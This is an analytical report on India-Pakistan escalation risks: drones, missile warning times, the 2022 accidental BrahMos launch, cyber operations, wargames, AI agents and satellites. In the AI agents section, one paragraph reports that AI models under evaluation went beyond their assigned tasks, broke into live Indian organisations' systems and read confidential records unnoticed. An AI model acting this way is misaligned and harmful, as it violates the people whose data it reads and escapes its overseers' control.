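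These lessons encourage both governments to take more risk next time. One interviewee told McClafferty that the next confrontation "will not start from zero" but from where the two sides stopped on 10 May. Public claims of victory add to the pressure, because a leader who has promised a harsher response will struggle to settle for less. A year later, Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reported that both militaries believed they could keep conventional operations limited. It also predicted a decisive advantage for whichever side struck first. If commanders on both sides come to believe that, they will have a reason to attack early in a crisis, even if neither side wants to use nuclear weapons.

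## Drones and conventional missiles

For most of their rivalry, India and Pakistan had two ways to attack each other without starting a full war. They could shell across the Line of Control, which was so common that it caused little alarm, or send troops or aircraft over it, which was rarer and riskier. Drones and accurate conventional missiles have added options between these two, and are a large part of why both militaries now think they can keep a war limited.

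India and Pakistan first used drones against each other in combat in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Led to the Recent Crisis Between India and Pakistan?* (2025). Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025) reports claims by officials on both sides that the two forces launched hundreds of drones over four nights. It describes a mix of small quadcopters and larger combat drones, many of them on one-way missions. India's drones included the Israeli Harpy and Harop, and Pakistan's included the Turkish Yiha-III. Each government had an interest in exaggerating the attack it faced, so "hundreds" is safer to read as an order of magnitude than as a count.

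### What drones add

Drones carry no pilot who can be captured. In 2019, Pakistan's capture of an Indian pilot set off a further crisis during its confrontation with India. The political scientist Christopher Clary recounts the episode in *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published by War on the Rocks. India reportedly threatened a missile attack if Pakistan did not return the pilot unharmed, and Modi later told election crowds that he had threatened a "night of bloodshed". A government that loses a drone such as the Harop can accept the financial loss without commenting publicly.

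Many drones are also cheap enough that an attacker can send dozens towards an air defence network just to see how it reacts. To shoot them down, the defender has to switch on radars, which reveals their positions, and use interceptors that may cost far more than the drones. The attacker can then attack the radars with a weapon such as the Harpy, which homes in on their signals.

The drones killed few people in May 2025, while shelling along the Line of Control, which both armies regard as routine, may have caused most of the deaths. A government that is under pressure to respond but wants to avoid killing many people could reasonably prefer drones to artillery or aircraft.

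India's commanders had much the same idea when they first planned an attack without the air force. But India used drones in addition to air strikes, and in the days between them, so having drones did not keep the air force out of the fighting.

### A limited reply, or the start of something larger

Brookings describes an emerging "grammar" of escalation in which some weapons alarm the other side more than others. Artillery is at the bottom. Ballistic missiles are at the top because they are fast and destructive and their use might foreshadow nuclear mobilisation. Cruise missiles are perhaps half a step below. Drones and loitering munitions fall into a "murky middle ground".

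Some evidence suggests that this middle ground is fairly safe. Neither military reacted to the nightly drone attacks with extreme alarm, and Brookings infers that militaries may use drones widely in future conflicts without causing much escalation. But this is a single case, and the drones did little damage. Brookings also warns that a drone strike that disabled an important radar could provoke a disproportionate response.

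Drone attacks can be hard to interpret because of the targets chosen. Destroying an air defence radar may be a limited reply that kills nobody, but an air force would also do it before a large attack, and a commander who has just lost a radar is less able to see whether one is coming. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani radars shortly before it struck air bases. India says the later strikes answered Pakistani attacks, in which case the radar strikes need not have been the first stage of a plan. Still, a Pakistani officer who took the radar strikes as preparation would have correctly expected further strikes. Pakistani officers therefore have good reason to respond sooner in a future crisis, and Brookings expects India's targeting to push Pakistani doctrine towards earlier mobilisation and faster escalation.

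Officials in both countries made matters worse by using the terms "missile" and "drone" imprecisely, and a loitering munition has features of both. Pakistan could also deny its first drone attacks more easily than it could have denied air strikes, because drones carry no pilot for India to capture and show on television.

Two months before the conflict, the Pakistani analyst Adil Sultan warned in *Unmanned, Unchecked* (2025) that both countries were expanding their drone programmes without clear engagement protocols, creating a high risk of miscalculation. After decades of shelling, the two armies know roughly what a barrage means and what response to expect, but they have only four nights of experience with drone attacks and disagree about who started them.

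### Which warhead is on the missile?

Firing a missile is a more serious step than sending a drone, and entanglement can leave the defender unsure how serious it is. The Express Tribune's *BrahMos misadventure* argues that no available detection system can easily establish whether an incoming BrahMos carries any payload. A defender who believes the missile can carry a nuclear warhead therefore has to consider that this one might.

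Sources disagree on whether BrahMos can carry a nuclear weapon. Indian media often describe it as nuclear-capable, and *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) reports that an unnamed Pakistani official described it the same way to Reuters in March 2022. But the US Air Force's intelligence centre for foreign missiles listed it as conventional in 2017, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) finds no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear weapon. An article in Scientific American also concludes that it was apparently not designed to carry one.

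The evidence suggests that the BrahMos is purely conventional. Pakistani officials have a reason to claim that it can also carry nuclear warheads, because the claim makes any Indian use of the missile look reckless and might discourage India from using it. Some may also believe the claim, and in a crisis a mistaken belief would affect Pakistan's decisions as much as a correct one.

The events of 2025 are mildly reassuring, because Pakistan responded with conventional weapons when India fired BrahMos missiles at it. Pakistani officers had plenty of context for judging that the missiles were not nuclear. India was openly fighting a conventional war, and a government starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to begin by firing a few missiles at runways. But both countries have other cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads, and a radar operator may not be able to tell one model from another.

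### The warning time

BrahMos flies at about Mach 2.8, or 2.8 times the speed of sound. Near sea level this is roughly 0.95 km per second. Its flight time over 300 km is therefore:

300 km ÷ 0.95 km per second ≈ 316 seconds, or 5 minutes 16 seconds

The same sum for other distances, with a slow propeller drone for comparison, gives these times:

| Distance to target | Missile at 0.95 km per second | Drone at 200 km per hour |
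|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 1 min 45 s | 30 min |
| 300 km | 5 min 16 s | 1 h 30 min |
| 500 km | 8 min 46 s | 2 h 30 min |
| 800 km | 14 min 2 s | 4 h |

The defender has less time than this because it must first detect the missile. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying objects from ground radars. A radar 30 metres above flat ground can detect a missile flying at 10 metres only once it is within about 36 km, which leaves less than 40 seconds. Radar can detect a missile at high altitude much sooner.

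Operators then need to confirm that the track is real and identify it, and someone has to reach a person with the authority to act. If detection takes one minute from launch, identification another minute and consultation 90 seconds, 1 minute 46 seconds of the original 5 minutes 16 seconds would remain. These times are optimistic for a tense night with dozens of drones on the same screens.

That much warning might be enough to fire an interceptor or get people into a shelter, but not for Pakistan to launch a nuclear weapon in reply if it still stores its warheads apart from their launchers. The short warning is dangerous mainly because leaders who expect less than two minutes to decide may raise the readiness of their forces early in a crisis, or let local commanders act without asking. Either step would make an error harder to correct.

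### The missile India fired by mistake

India and Pakistan have had one real test of how they handle an accidental missile launch. On the evening of 9 March 2022, Pakistani radar picked up a fast-moving object, a BrahMos missile, 104 km inside India, near the city of Sirsa. It flew south-west for 70 to 80 km, turned north-west and crossed the border about three minutes after detection. Less than four minutes later it crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. It damaged civilian property but injured nobody, though several airliners were flying close to its path.

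The figures Pakistan published the next day are hard to reconcile. Its air force said the missile flew at between Mach 2.5 and Mach 3. But it also said the missile covered 124 km of Pakistani territory in 3 minutes 46 seconds, an average of about 0.55 km per second, or less than Mach 2. Either the missile slowed down a great deal or one of the figures is wrong.

Indian officials also disputed the track, saying the missile was launched near Ambala, almost 175 km from where Pakistan first saw it. The Federation of American Scientists thinks India is probably right, because there is a known BrahMos base near Ambala and none near Sirsa. If so, the missile had been in the air for at least three minutes before Pakistan detected it.

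India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during "routine maintenance". The Indian Air Force later gave the Delhi High Court a different explanation, which The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan* reproduces from the Economic Times. It said a convoy carrying missiles on a mobile launcher was due to drive out for an inspection. The convoy's commander should have made sure the crew disconnected the missiles from the launcher's junction box, but did not. The crew knew the missiles were still connected and failed to stop the launcher's commander from carrying out "an unsafe act of launching". An Indian newspaper had earlier reported that a simulation exercise had gone wrong, which would explain why anyone was running through a launch sequence.

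The air force dismissed three officers in August 2022 for departing from standard procedure (Kadidal, 2022). One of them, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, went to court. He blamed two other officers, saying they had overridden on-screen safety messages and a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. The air force replied that Sharma had been inside the launcher throughout and could have prevented the launch. It had chosen not to court-martial the three officers, partly to keep sensitive details secret.

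This secrecy has left room for suspicion. The Pakistani scholar Atia Ali Kazmi, writing for the Center for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, rejects the accident explanation, citing Sharma's reference to a "live weapon". An accident still seems much more likely, because it is hard to see what India could have gained by deliberately firing one missile at no particular target, then dismissing three of its officers and admitting embarrassment in open court.

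India's silence afterwards is harder to excuse. BrahMos does not appear to have a self-destruct mechanism, so after the launch India could limit the danger only by calling Pakistan. Pakistani officials say India did not use the military hotline. India made its first public statement on 11 March, two days after the launch and a day after Pakistan's military had briefed the press. A 1991 agreement requires each side to investigate any inadvertent airspace violation promptly and inform the other's air force of the results without delay. Clary suggests that India may not have known where the missile had gone, or may have hoped that Pakistan would not find it. India's defence minister told parliament only that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan.

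Pakistan reportedly stopped all military and civilian flights for almost six hours and kept frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert until 14 March. Some media accounts cited by War on the Rocks suggest that Pakistani leaders considered retaliation, and perhaps prepared for it, until an inspection of the crash site found no meaningful damage. In public the military was restrained. It called the missile "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain what had happened, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement*.

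Restraint was easy partly because the missile was alone, had no warhead and killed nobody, and relations between India and Pakistan were calm. *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (South Asian Voices) adds that there were none of the Indian troop movements or intercepted messages that would accompany a real attack. Pakistan also did not have to decide anything before the missile landed. Its military said it had not tried to shoot the missile down because different rules apply in peacetime.

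Most of these reassurances would have been missing on the night of 9 May 2025, when a stray BrahMos would have looked like all the others. In 2023 the Indian government's lawyer told the Delhi court that the 2022 launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. The lawyer was defending the dismissals and had reason to stress the danger, but governments rarely admit this.

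### The build-up since May 2025

Both countries have since been buying and testing more of the weapons they used. Summar Iqbal Babar, a Pakistani academic, lists many of the new missiles in a commentary for CISS (2026). Pakistan set up an Army Rocket Force Command in August 2025 to bring its conventional missiles under one headquarters. By Babar's account, Pakistan tested the 400 km-range Fatah-II in April 2026 and the 750 km-range Fatah-IV cruise missile in May. India fired a salvo of Pralay missiles from a single launcher in December 2025. The Pralay has a range of 500 km and can carry an anti-runway warhead. Babar also says India plans to extend the range of BrahMos to about 800 km.

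Babar presents India's missiles as tools of coercion and Pakistan's as "deterrence by denial", meaning they would stop an Indian attack from succeeding rather than punish India for it. This distinction is hard to sustain, because a cruise missile with a 750 km range can reach Delhi, and Babar himself says it lets Pakistan strike deeper inside India. Each side could use its new missiles to hit the other's air bases early in a war, which gives both a reason to strike first.

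A separate rocket force could reduce confusion over whether a missile carries a nuclear or conventional warhead. If Pakistan kept all its Fatah missiles under a command with no nuclear role, India would have better grounds for assuming that a missile from one of its units was conventional. But India would have to know which unit had fired, and a Fatah-II may look much like one of Pakistan's nuclear-capable ballistic missiles on radar. India would also have to believe that Pakistan was respecting the separation.

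Pakistan's largest known drone purchase is from the Turkish manufacturer Pasifik Teknoloji, which announced it on 4 May 2026 in a stock market notice, *Özel Durum Açıklaması (Genel)* (2026). The English version on KAP, Turkey's disclosure platform for listed companies, lists 100,000 MERKÜT attack drones, 500 DELİ loitering munitions, 500 KORGAN ground units and 35 unmanned helicopters, but describes the buyer only as an organisation in a "friendly and allied country". A later company filing identified the buyer as NRTC, a Pakistani state electronics company. After field tests and pilot training, the two companies signed a final three-year agreement on 18 September that includes local assembly and production, according to Savunma Günlüğü's *Pasifik Teknoloji'den Pakistan'a Stratejik İHA Ortaklığı ve Teknoloji Aktarımı* (2026).

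Pakistan is to receive 100,000 MERKÜT drones, but they are short-range weapons. An operator steers each drone through a camera on its nose, and it can fly for 20 to 30 minutes and up to 8 km, according to Militarnyi's *Turkey to Supply Pakistan With 100,000 MERKÜT FPV Drones and Localize Production* (2026). From Pakistani territory, it could hit Indian positions along the border and little else. Its warhead scatters 1,000 small steel balls, which makes it more dangerous to soldiers and light vehicles than to tanks.

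The purchase could therefore either lower or raise nuclear risk. Large numbers of cheap drones would increase India's losses in a ground attack, and if the Pakistani army could stop such an attack by conventional means, it would have less need for the Nasr. But the same drones could make everyday skirmishes along the Line of Control deadlier and give either government more deaths to avenge. Local production would also let Pakistan replace lost drones and keep fighting longer.

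Pakistan is pursuing other suppliers. In December 2025 Profit's *Türkiye to assemble combat drones in Pakistan, deepening defence cooperation* (2025) relayed a report that Turkey was negotiating to build a plant in Pakistan for long-endurance combat drones. In September 2026 Pakistan's army signed a memorandum with Powerus, an American manufacturer, that included an initial order of undisclosed value, according to Geo News' *Pakistan Army, US drone maker Powerus sign MoU including initial order* (2026). Powerus is also selling to India, according to the headline of the Dominican Republic Post's *Pakistan’s new drone deal is with Trump-backed firm also selling to India* (2026).

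Some Indians worry less about Pakistan's army using such drones than about militants getting hold of them. Syed Ata Hasnain, a retired general who is now governor of the Indian state of Bihar, sets out this concern in *Beyond Conventional War*. He notes that smugglers already fly drugs and weapons across the border, and that India's Border Security Force seized 294 drones in Punjab in 2024. Drones were also used to attack an Indian air force station at Jammu in June 2021. Hasnain offers no evidence that Pakistan intends to give the Turkish drones to militants, but argues that cheap drones could let such groups strike with fewer recruits and less local support, and make it harder to tell who was responsible.

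The lack of gunmen to capture or identify after a drone attack would matter most at the start of a crisis. Brookings observes that the Indian public has come to expect retaliation rather than investigation, so an Indian government could face demands to strike within days, on weaker evidence than it had after Pahalgam.

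## Cyber operations

A cyber operation may leave only a few unfamiliar files, and the government that finds them has to work out who put them there and why. Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) divides such operations into espionage, which copies data from a computer system without damaging it, and attack, which stops the system from working properly, usually by corrupting its data or blocking access to them.

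Pakistan's army opened a cyber division in 2018. India said in 2019 that it was developing a defence cyber agency, and in 2024 it announced a military doctrine for cyberspace that includes offensive operations. According to a commentary from the Stimson Center's cyber programme, researchers associate the hacking groups Transparent Tribe and SideCopy with Pakistan, and Sidewinder and Patchwork with India.

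There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan has broken into the other's nuclear command and control. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, stresses that covert control of such a system would be hard to gain, but warns that attempts could cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis. Acton also worries mainly that a government will wrongly believe its nuclear weapons are under attack, and he describes the fear of being disarmed as already acute in Pakistan. An intrusion meant only for spying could trigger that fear, as could an attack on a network shared by conventional and nuclear forces, or an operation by a third party.

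### Spying that looks like an attack

In a crisis, India would badly want to know whether Pakistan was moving warheads out of storage. Satellites in low orbit cannot watch one site continuously, but an intruder in the right Pakistani military network might be able to. The purpose could be entirely defensive, since Indian leaders would have less reason to fear a nuclear strike if they could see that the warheads had not moved.

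Pakistani officers who discovered an intrusion could not easily tell whether the code could only copy data or could also disable the system, and Acton points out that the analysis may take longer than the crisis allows. Even harmless code would show that someone had found a way in, which could later be used to install something worse. A stolen list of launcher locations would reassure India that the launchers were still in their garrisons, but India could also use it to target them.

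Governments may also mistake ordinary failures for cyber attacks. A good cyber attack is hard to detect, so finding no trace of one is only weak evidence that none occurred. A communications link that fails because its equipment is old may look like sabotage, especially to an operator who would otherwise be blamed.

Acton thinks a cyber "kill switch" that permanently shut down a nuclear command system is fanciful, because a government with enough time could find other ways to pass on its orders. An attacker could at most hope for a "pause button". A pause could still hurt Pakistan, which would probably have to bring warheads and launchers together before firing, because a delay in the first messages would delay every later step. But separate storage also gives Pakistan's leaders time to investigate a fault before anyone can launch a weapon in panic.

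Fear of hacking could lead them to give up that time. Acton describes two precautions that a worried government might take even in peacetime. It could remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, in case a hacker used them to block authorised use. It could also authorise field commanders to fire if they lost contact with the capital. Both steps would make the arsenal harder to disable but would increase the risk of its being used by mistake.

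### Networks that serve two forces

In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani radars with loitering munitions. In a future conflict it might try to shut them down by cyber attack instead, which would kill nobody and could seem more moderate. But if Pakistan relied on the same radars to warn of a nuclear attack, its commanders would lose that warning during a war in which some incoming missiles might carry nuclear warheads. Writing from Pakistan, Babar and Abbasi similarly argue in *Emerging Technologies and the Threat to South Asian Security* that dual-purpose command systems are vulnerable in cyberspace, and that new technologies could push leaders towards nuclear use in the mistaken belief that the enemy is about to launch.

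A cyberattack can also spread further than its planners intended. Malicious software travels along connections between networks, some of which the attacker may not know about. This makes unintended damage harder to estimate than it is for a bomb, whose reach is limited by geography. Attacks are also difficult to rehearse, because defenders who notice the software will close the opening it used.

Nur Khan air base shares a military cantonment with the Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear forces. If Indian hackers cut power to the base, they might also cut it to the division's offices. Backup generators should keep the offices running, but the division's officers would still have to work out why India had cut their power.

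Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the danger depends on how a country has built its networks. A network that sends everything through a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring much of it down. A network of many small nodes with many routes between them can lose several nodes and keep working. The table shows which danger Schneider considers most likely under each design.

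| | Few large hubs, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and conventional forces share the network | Inadvertent nuclear use | Accidental nuclear use |
| Nuclear forces have their own network | Deliberate nuclear use | Most resistant to cyber attack, but the costliest and least efficient |

An attacker who is confident of crippling a network that serves only nuclear forces has a reason to strike first. When conventional forces also depend on that network's hubs, the hubs become attractive targets in a conventional war, and an attacker may damage nuclear command without meaning to. A large, complicated shared network is harder to cripple, but its operators may not foresee how it will behave when part of it fails.

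Schneider's examples are mostly American, and India and Pakistan keep the layout of their networks secret. Their public disclosures suggest that the networks have a small number of hubs. In Pakistan, almost everything runs through the Strategic Plans Division. Nuclear states accept such tight control because it protects against a rogue launch, even though it gives an opponent a short list of targets.

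Schneider worries more about false data than lost data. Stuxnet, a computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy Iranian uranium centrifuges, also showed the plant's operators normal-looking readings to hide the cause. If Pakistani officers discovered one false track on an air defence screen, they might stop trusting the true ones. In wargames and Cold War false alarms, people have so far been cautious about nuclear warnings they suspected were false, but officers in South Asia would have much less time to become suspicious.

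### Blaming the wrong government

In 2019, malware turned up at Kudankulam, a nuclear power plant in southern India. The operator, the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, said the malware had infected a computer on the administrative network, which is separate from the systems that control the reactors. Some analysts suspected Pakistan, but cybersecurity firms found signs of the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea, as Pytlak's programme recounts. No government publicly assigned blame.

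Kudankulam produces electricity rather than weapons, and the intrusion is not known to have affected the reactors. The case is worrying mainly because Pakistan was a plausible suspect. In February of the same year, India and Pakistan had bombed each other's territory. If the intrusion had become known that month, India's leaders might have had to respond before the technical evidence pointed away from Pakistan.

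A Russian operation came even closer to producing a false accusation. The technology companies Microsoft and Lumen found that Turla, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, had broken into the network of SideCopy, a Pakistani hacking group, and used it to spy on the Indian military. An Indian investigator tracing the spying would have found SideCopy and had little reason to look further.

Investigators usually begin with the internet address an attack appears to come from, but attackers routinely work through computers in other countries. During the May 2025 conflict, Maharashtra Cyber, an Indian state agency, reported a surge of attacks from Pakistan, Indonesia, Morocco and Bangladesh. The attacks from the last three countries could have been the work of sympathetic volunteers, Pakistanis hiding their location, or somebody else using the war as cover.

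Neither India nor Pakistan has an official policy on public attribution. According to Pytlak's programme, a loose group of agencies pools technical and intelligence findings, and outsiders cannot tell what standard of proof it applies. Leaders then decide case by case whether to accuse anyone. They often prefer to stay silent, because an accusation may reveal how much their agencies can detect and may create public pressure to retaliate.

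Silence about past intrusions has probably helped keep them from becoming crises, but it would be a disadvantage in a crisis where a government needed others to believe it. If India accused Pakistan of sabotaging a power station, neither Pakistan nor an American mediator would have a published standard for judging the evidence. A sincere Pakistani denial would be just as hard to believe, particularly after Pakistan denied drone attacks in 2025 that it appears to have made. Pakistan's record of supporting militants also makes many Indians ready to blame it for an attack before much evidence is public. A third party that wanted to start a fight could exploit this.

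Pakistan has also made misattribution more dangerous. Its 2021 cyber security policy says it will regard a cyber attack on critical infrastructure as an act of aggression and respond appropriately. This may deter some attackers, but the policy commits Pakistan to respond without specifying how it would identify who was responsible.

### Attacks and claims in May 2025

The May 2025 conflict was the first India-Pakistan crisis in which both sides' media openly reported cyber operations as part of the fighting. Humayun (2026), in *South Asia's Escalation Problem in 2026*, describes data breaches and denial-of-service attacks against government, defence and critical infrastructure networks. He calls the scale of these operations unprecedented, but says many were technically limited and judges that both countries absorbed them fairly well.

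Pakistani media falsely reported that a cyber attack had disabled about 70 per cent of India's electricity grid. The Indian government's fact-checking unit denied the report, and there was no blackout on that scale, which would have left hundreds of millions of people without power. Other Pakistani reports were more modest, saying that the military's cyber wing had disrupted a communications network and affected power distribution lines and government websites. Some local disruption is possible, but there is no public technical evidence of damage to the power system.

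Hackers sympathetic to India leaked data from Pakistan's tax authority and attacked other digital infrastructure. It is unknown whether the Indian government directed any of them.

Maharashtra Cyber said it had counted about 1.5 million attempted attacks, of which about 150 succeeded. A single hacker's software can make thousands of automated attempts in an hour, so neither the number of attempts nor the low success rate is a good measure of the danger. The 150 successes are also hard to assess without knowing which systems the attackers entered, since 150 defaced websites would matter less than one breach of an air defence network.

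The false grid claim could have mattered more than the real attacks. Indians who believed it might have demanded a response to an attack that had not worked, and Pakistani commanders who believed it would have overestimated the harm they had done and the retaliation to expect.

### The firebreak argument

Neither India nor Pakistan is known to have responded to a cyber attack in May 2025 with a missile strike. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider offered a general explanation for such restraint in 2019. They argued that people respond to the means of an attack as well as its effects, and that treating a cyber attack as less escalatory than a physical attack that does the same harm acts as a firebreak against escalation.

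*Responding to Uncertainty* summarises Kreps and Schneider's survey finding that the public is less willing to support retaliation for a cyber operation than for a physical attack with the same effects, though nobody is sure why. Schneider, who has run wargames for over a decade, said in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that players also react completely differently to the two. But public restraint seems to weaken as the harm grows. In an experiment reported in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023), Americans generally favoured retaliation in kind, but became willing to go further as the economic damage and deaths increased.

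*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that cyber operations can relieve pressure in some geopolitical conditions and start a conflict in others. An essay for the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* objects that nobody had seen such operations used in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers, and that research gives no grounds for confidence that they would be safe. Nuclear-armed rivals did use them in the May 2025 crisis, but that case is weak evidence for the firebreak. Both governments were already exchanging missiles, which gave them more urgent reasons to retaliate than cyberattacks such as the leak of a tax database, and no known cyberattack reached nuclear command.

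*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to study how cyber operations might affect nuclear stability. About 70 per cent of the players were American, and many had military, government or technical experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more intense scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

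Only the cyber balance differed between teams. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, though for an unknown length of time. Others were told that the neighbour had the same weapon against them, and the rest faced both conditions or neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used the cyber weapon in the second scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
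|---|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness of its own | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| A weakness of its own | 28% | Had none | None |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | None |

Vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. Many became more cautious, partly because they doubted that the weapons would work. Having the cyber weapon proved more dangerous than being vulnerable to it. Many players chose it because they saw it as covert and less escalatory, which is the attacker's version of the firebreak idea. They then treated the neighbour's supposed paralysis as an opportunity. Of the 43 teams that wrote plans to stop the neighbour using its nuclear weapons, 39 relied on the cyber attack, and 19 of those combined it with other attacks. Over 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their second plan anyway.

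Some vulnerable teams chose to remove the separation between cyber attacks and nuclear use. One authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on its command system, and planned to tell its neighbour about this policy. The threat might deter hackers, but it would also mean that a software fault could cause a nuclear war.

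The difference between 21 and 11 per cent should be treated with caution because it depends on a few decisions. Only 9 per cent of second-scenario games, about ten teams at most, included nuclear use. The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon better than a real one would probably be. Teams knew they were vulnerable but never experienced the attack, because no opponent responded to their moves. The game therefore shows how leaders might behave when they fear for their nuclear command, but not what they would do if it failed.

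India and Pakistan resemble the two fictional states in having arsenals of similar size and a disputed region between them. Unlike those states, they are unequal in conventional strength, and 40 per cent or more of the players Schneider and colleagues asked said that an unequal opponent would have led them to use more cyber operations. The firebreak probably holds for defaced websites and stolen tax records, but nobody has tested whether it holds for attacks on nuclear command. An attacker who assumes it does may do something that the victim regards as the start of a disarming strike. Any ban on such attacks would have to overcome the temptation to carry them out, and neither side could reliably check that the other was complying.

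### AI agents and faster intrusions

An AI agent is software that can plan its own work, issue commands and use online tools for hours without a person directing each step. India's Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) warned in 2026 about how such systems affect cyber security. In an April advisory quoted in *India Raises the Alarm* (Kumar, 2026), it said that AI was "lowering the barrier to orchestrating complex cyber attacks". In a May guide for defenders, it added that AI shortens the time attackers need to find and exploit a weakness (CERT-In, 2026).

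By October CERT-In was describing actual intrusions. On the 15th it published an alert in its *Advisories*, rated critical, about a campaign in which criminals used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations. The tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours, and several agents could work in parallel. Victims who had only partly repaired their systems suffered larger attacks within days.

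The May 2025 conflict lasted four days. Without AI, hackers who started work after India's first strikes might have achieved little before the ceasefire, unless they had already broken in. AI could let them start after a morning air strike and do damage by evening. Investigators can use AI too, but leaders would still need time to check the findings and decide whether to believe them.

Cheap tools also increase the number of possible culprits. The volunteers who joined in during 2025 mostly used simple methods. If similar groups can now run intrusions that once needed a skilled team, a sophisticated attack is weaker evidence that a government was behind it. A government could more plausibly blame volunteers for an attack it had ordered. Wrongly accused governments would also find it harder to prove their innocence.

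CERT-In found that every AI-driven incident it examined involved conventional weaknesses, such as exposed login details. Organisations can fix many of these without advanced technology, and can use their own AI agents to search for them before attackers do. Nuclear command networks are probably much better protected than ordinary businesses, and no AI agent is known to have entered one. Suppliers, power companies and administrative networks like the one at Kudankulam are easier targets, so intrusions that only look like attacks on nuclear systems will probably increase sooner than actual attacks on them.

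The October alert also describes intrusions by AI models. Several AI companies told CERT-In that their models, while being evaluated on the internet, had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered the live systems of Indian organisations. The models read business records, including personal and confidential material. No person had ordered the intrusions or chosen the targets, but an investigator who found one on a defence contractor's network during a crisis would naturally suspect Pakistan or China. None of the affected organisations had noticed the access, and India learned of it only because the companies reviewed their own records and reported what they found.

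## Satellites, counterspace weapons and outside powers

India and Pakistan both relied on satellites in the May 2025 conflict, including some they did not own. India bought images from American and European companies. Pakistan used Chinese navigation signals and, by some accounts, received much more help. An attack on these systems could leave a government without information it needs in a crisis, and could draw another country into the fighting.

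### What satellites do in a crisis

Imaging satellites photograph bases, roads and ports. Cloud blocks the view of optical satellites, but radar satellites work at night and in any weather. Other satellites intercept radio and radar signals, which can show that an air defence unit has switched on its radar. Communications satellites carry orders and data to ships, aircraft and mountain posts. Navigation satellites broadcast timed signals that soldiers, drones and missiles use to calculate their positions.

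Most imaging satellites fly low. A satellite at 500 km circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and can image a given base for only a few minutes per pass, so a government needs many of them to watch a place closely. Communications satellites usually orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, where they stay over the same region.

In South Asia Defence & Strategic Review's *India's Spacepower in Op Sindoor and the Challenge of the China-Pak Axis*, A.K. Bhatt describes how satellites, reportedly about ten of them, supported India's Operation Sindoor. Optical satellites checked targets and damage, radar satellites covered the cloudy periods, and the NavIC navigation system helped guide weapons. But India had too few radar satellites for constant coverage, and images reached field units slowly because they first went through central agencies. Bhatt, a retired Indian general, heads an association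 of space companies that want to build more satellites, which gives him a reason to stress the gaps.

### What each side owns, buys and borrows

India has a larger and more varied satellite fleet than Pakistan. The table draws on Bhatt's interview and two studies: *India's Space Policy* (Scholz, 2026), written for a German research institute, and *Pakistani Space Program Getting a Chinese Boost* (Chopra, 2026), written by a retired Indian air marshal.

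| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Cartosat (optical) and RISAT (radar) series | PRSS-1, PakTES-1A and several newer satellites, including PRSC-EO3 |
| Signals interception | EMISAT | No satellite publicly known |
| Communications | GSAT-7 (navy), GSAT-7A (air force), GSAT-6 (army) | PAKSAT-1R and PAKSAT-MM1R |
| Navigation | NavIC, with three working satellites in March 2026 | Access to China's BeiDou, which has about 30 satellites |
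| Launches | Own rockets, plus some foreign ones | Mostly Chinese rockets |
| Outside help | American government data; images from Maxar, ICEYE and Airbus | Chinese support, of disputed extent |

NavIC is the weakest part of India's fleet. A receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its three coordinates and the error in its clock. With three, NavIC cannot give a full position by itself, so Indian forces have to add signals from a foreign system such as the American GPS. The Week's *NVS-03* (2026) reported in August that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) planned to launch another NavIC satellite in early September. The army is also waiting for its first dedicated communications satellite, which officials now expect around mid-2028, according to Hindustan Times' *Army’s communications satellite likely by mid-2028* (2026).

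India's main remedy for its surveillance gaps is a programme of 52 military satellites, which the government approved in 2024. Herald Goa's *India to launch 52 surveillance satellites by 2029 in defense space push* puts the cost at ₹26,968 crore, or about $3.2 billion. ISRO is to supply 21 of the satellites and three private companies the other 31. In early 2025 military sources told Deccan Herald (2025) to expect the first batch in 2027–28. After the May conflict the government sped up the programme, aiming for a first launch in April 2026 and the last by 2029.

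An ISRO rocket failed on 18 May 2025, eight days after the ceasefire, destroying a radar satellite. Another failed in January 2026 while carrying a surveillance satellite built by India's defence research agency. ISRO then launched nothing until 4 September 2026, when it launched EOS-05 (Lele 2026, *ISRO’s comeback with the successful launch of EOS-05*). EOS-05 is meant to watch a wide area continuously from a high orbit, but its sharpest sensor cannot make out details smaller than about 42 metres, so it could show a flood or a large fire but not a missile launcher.

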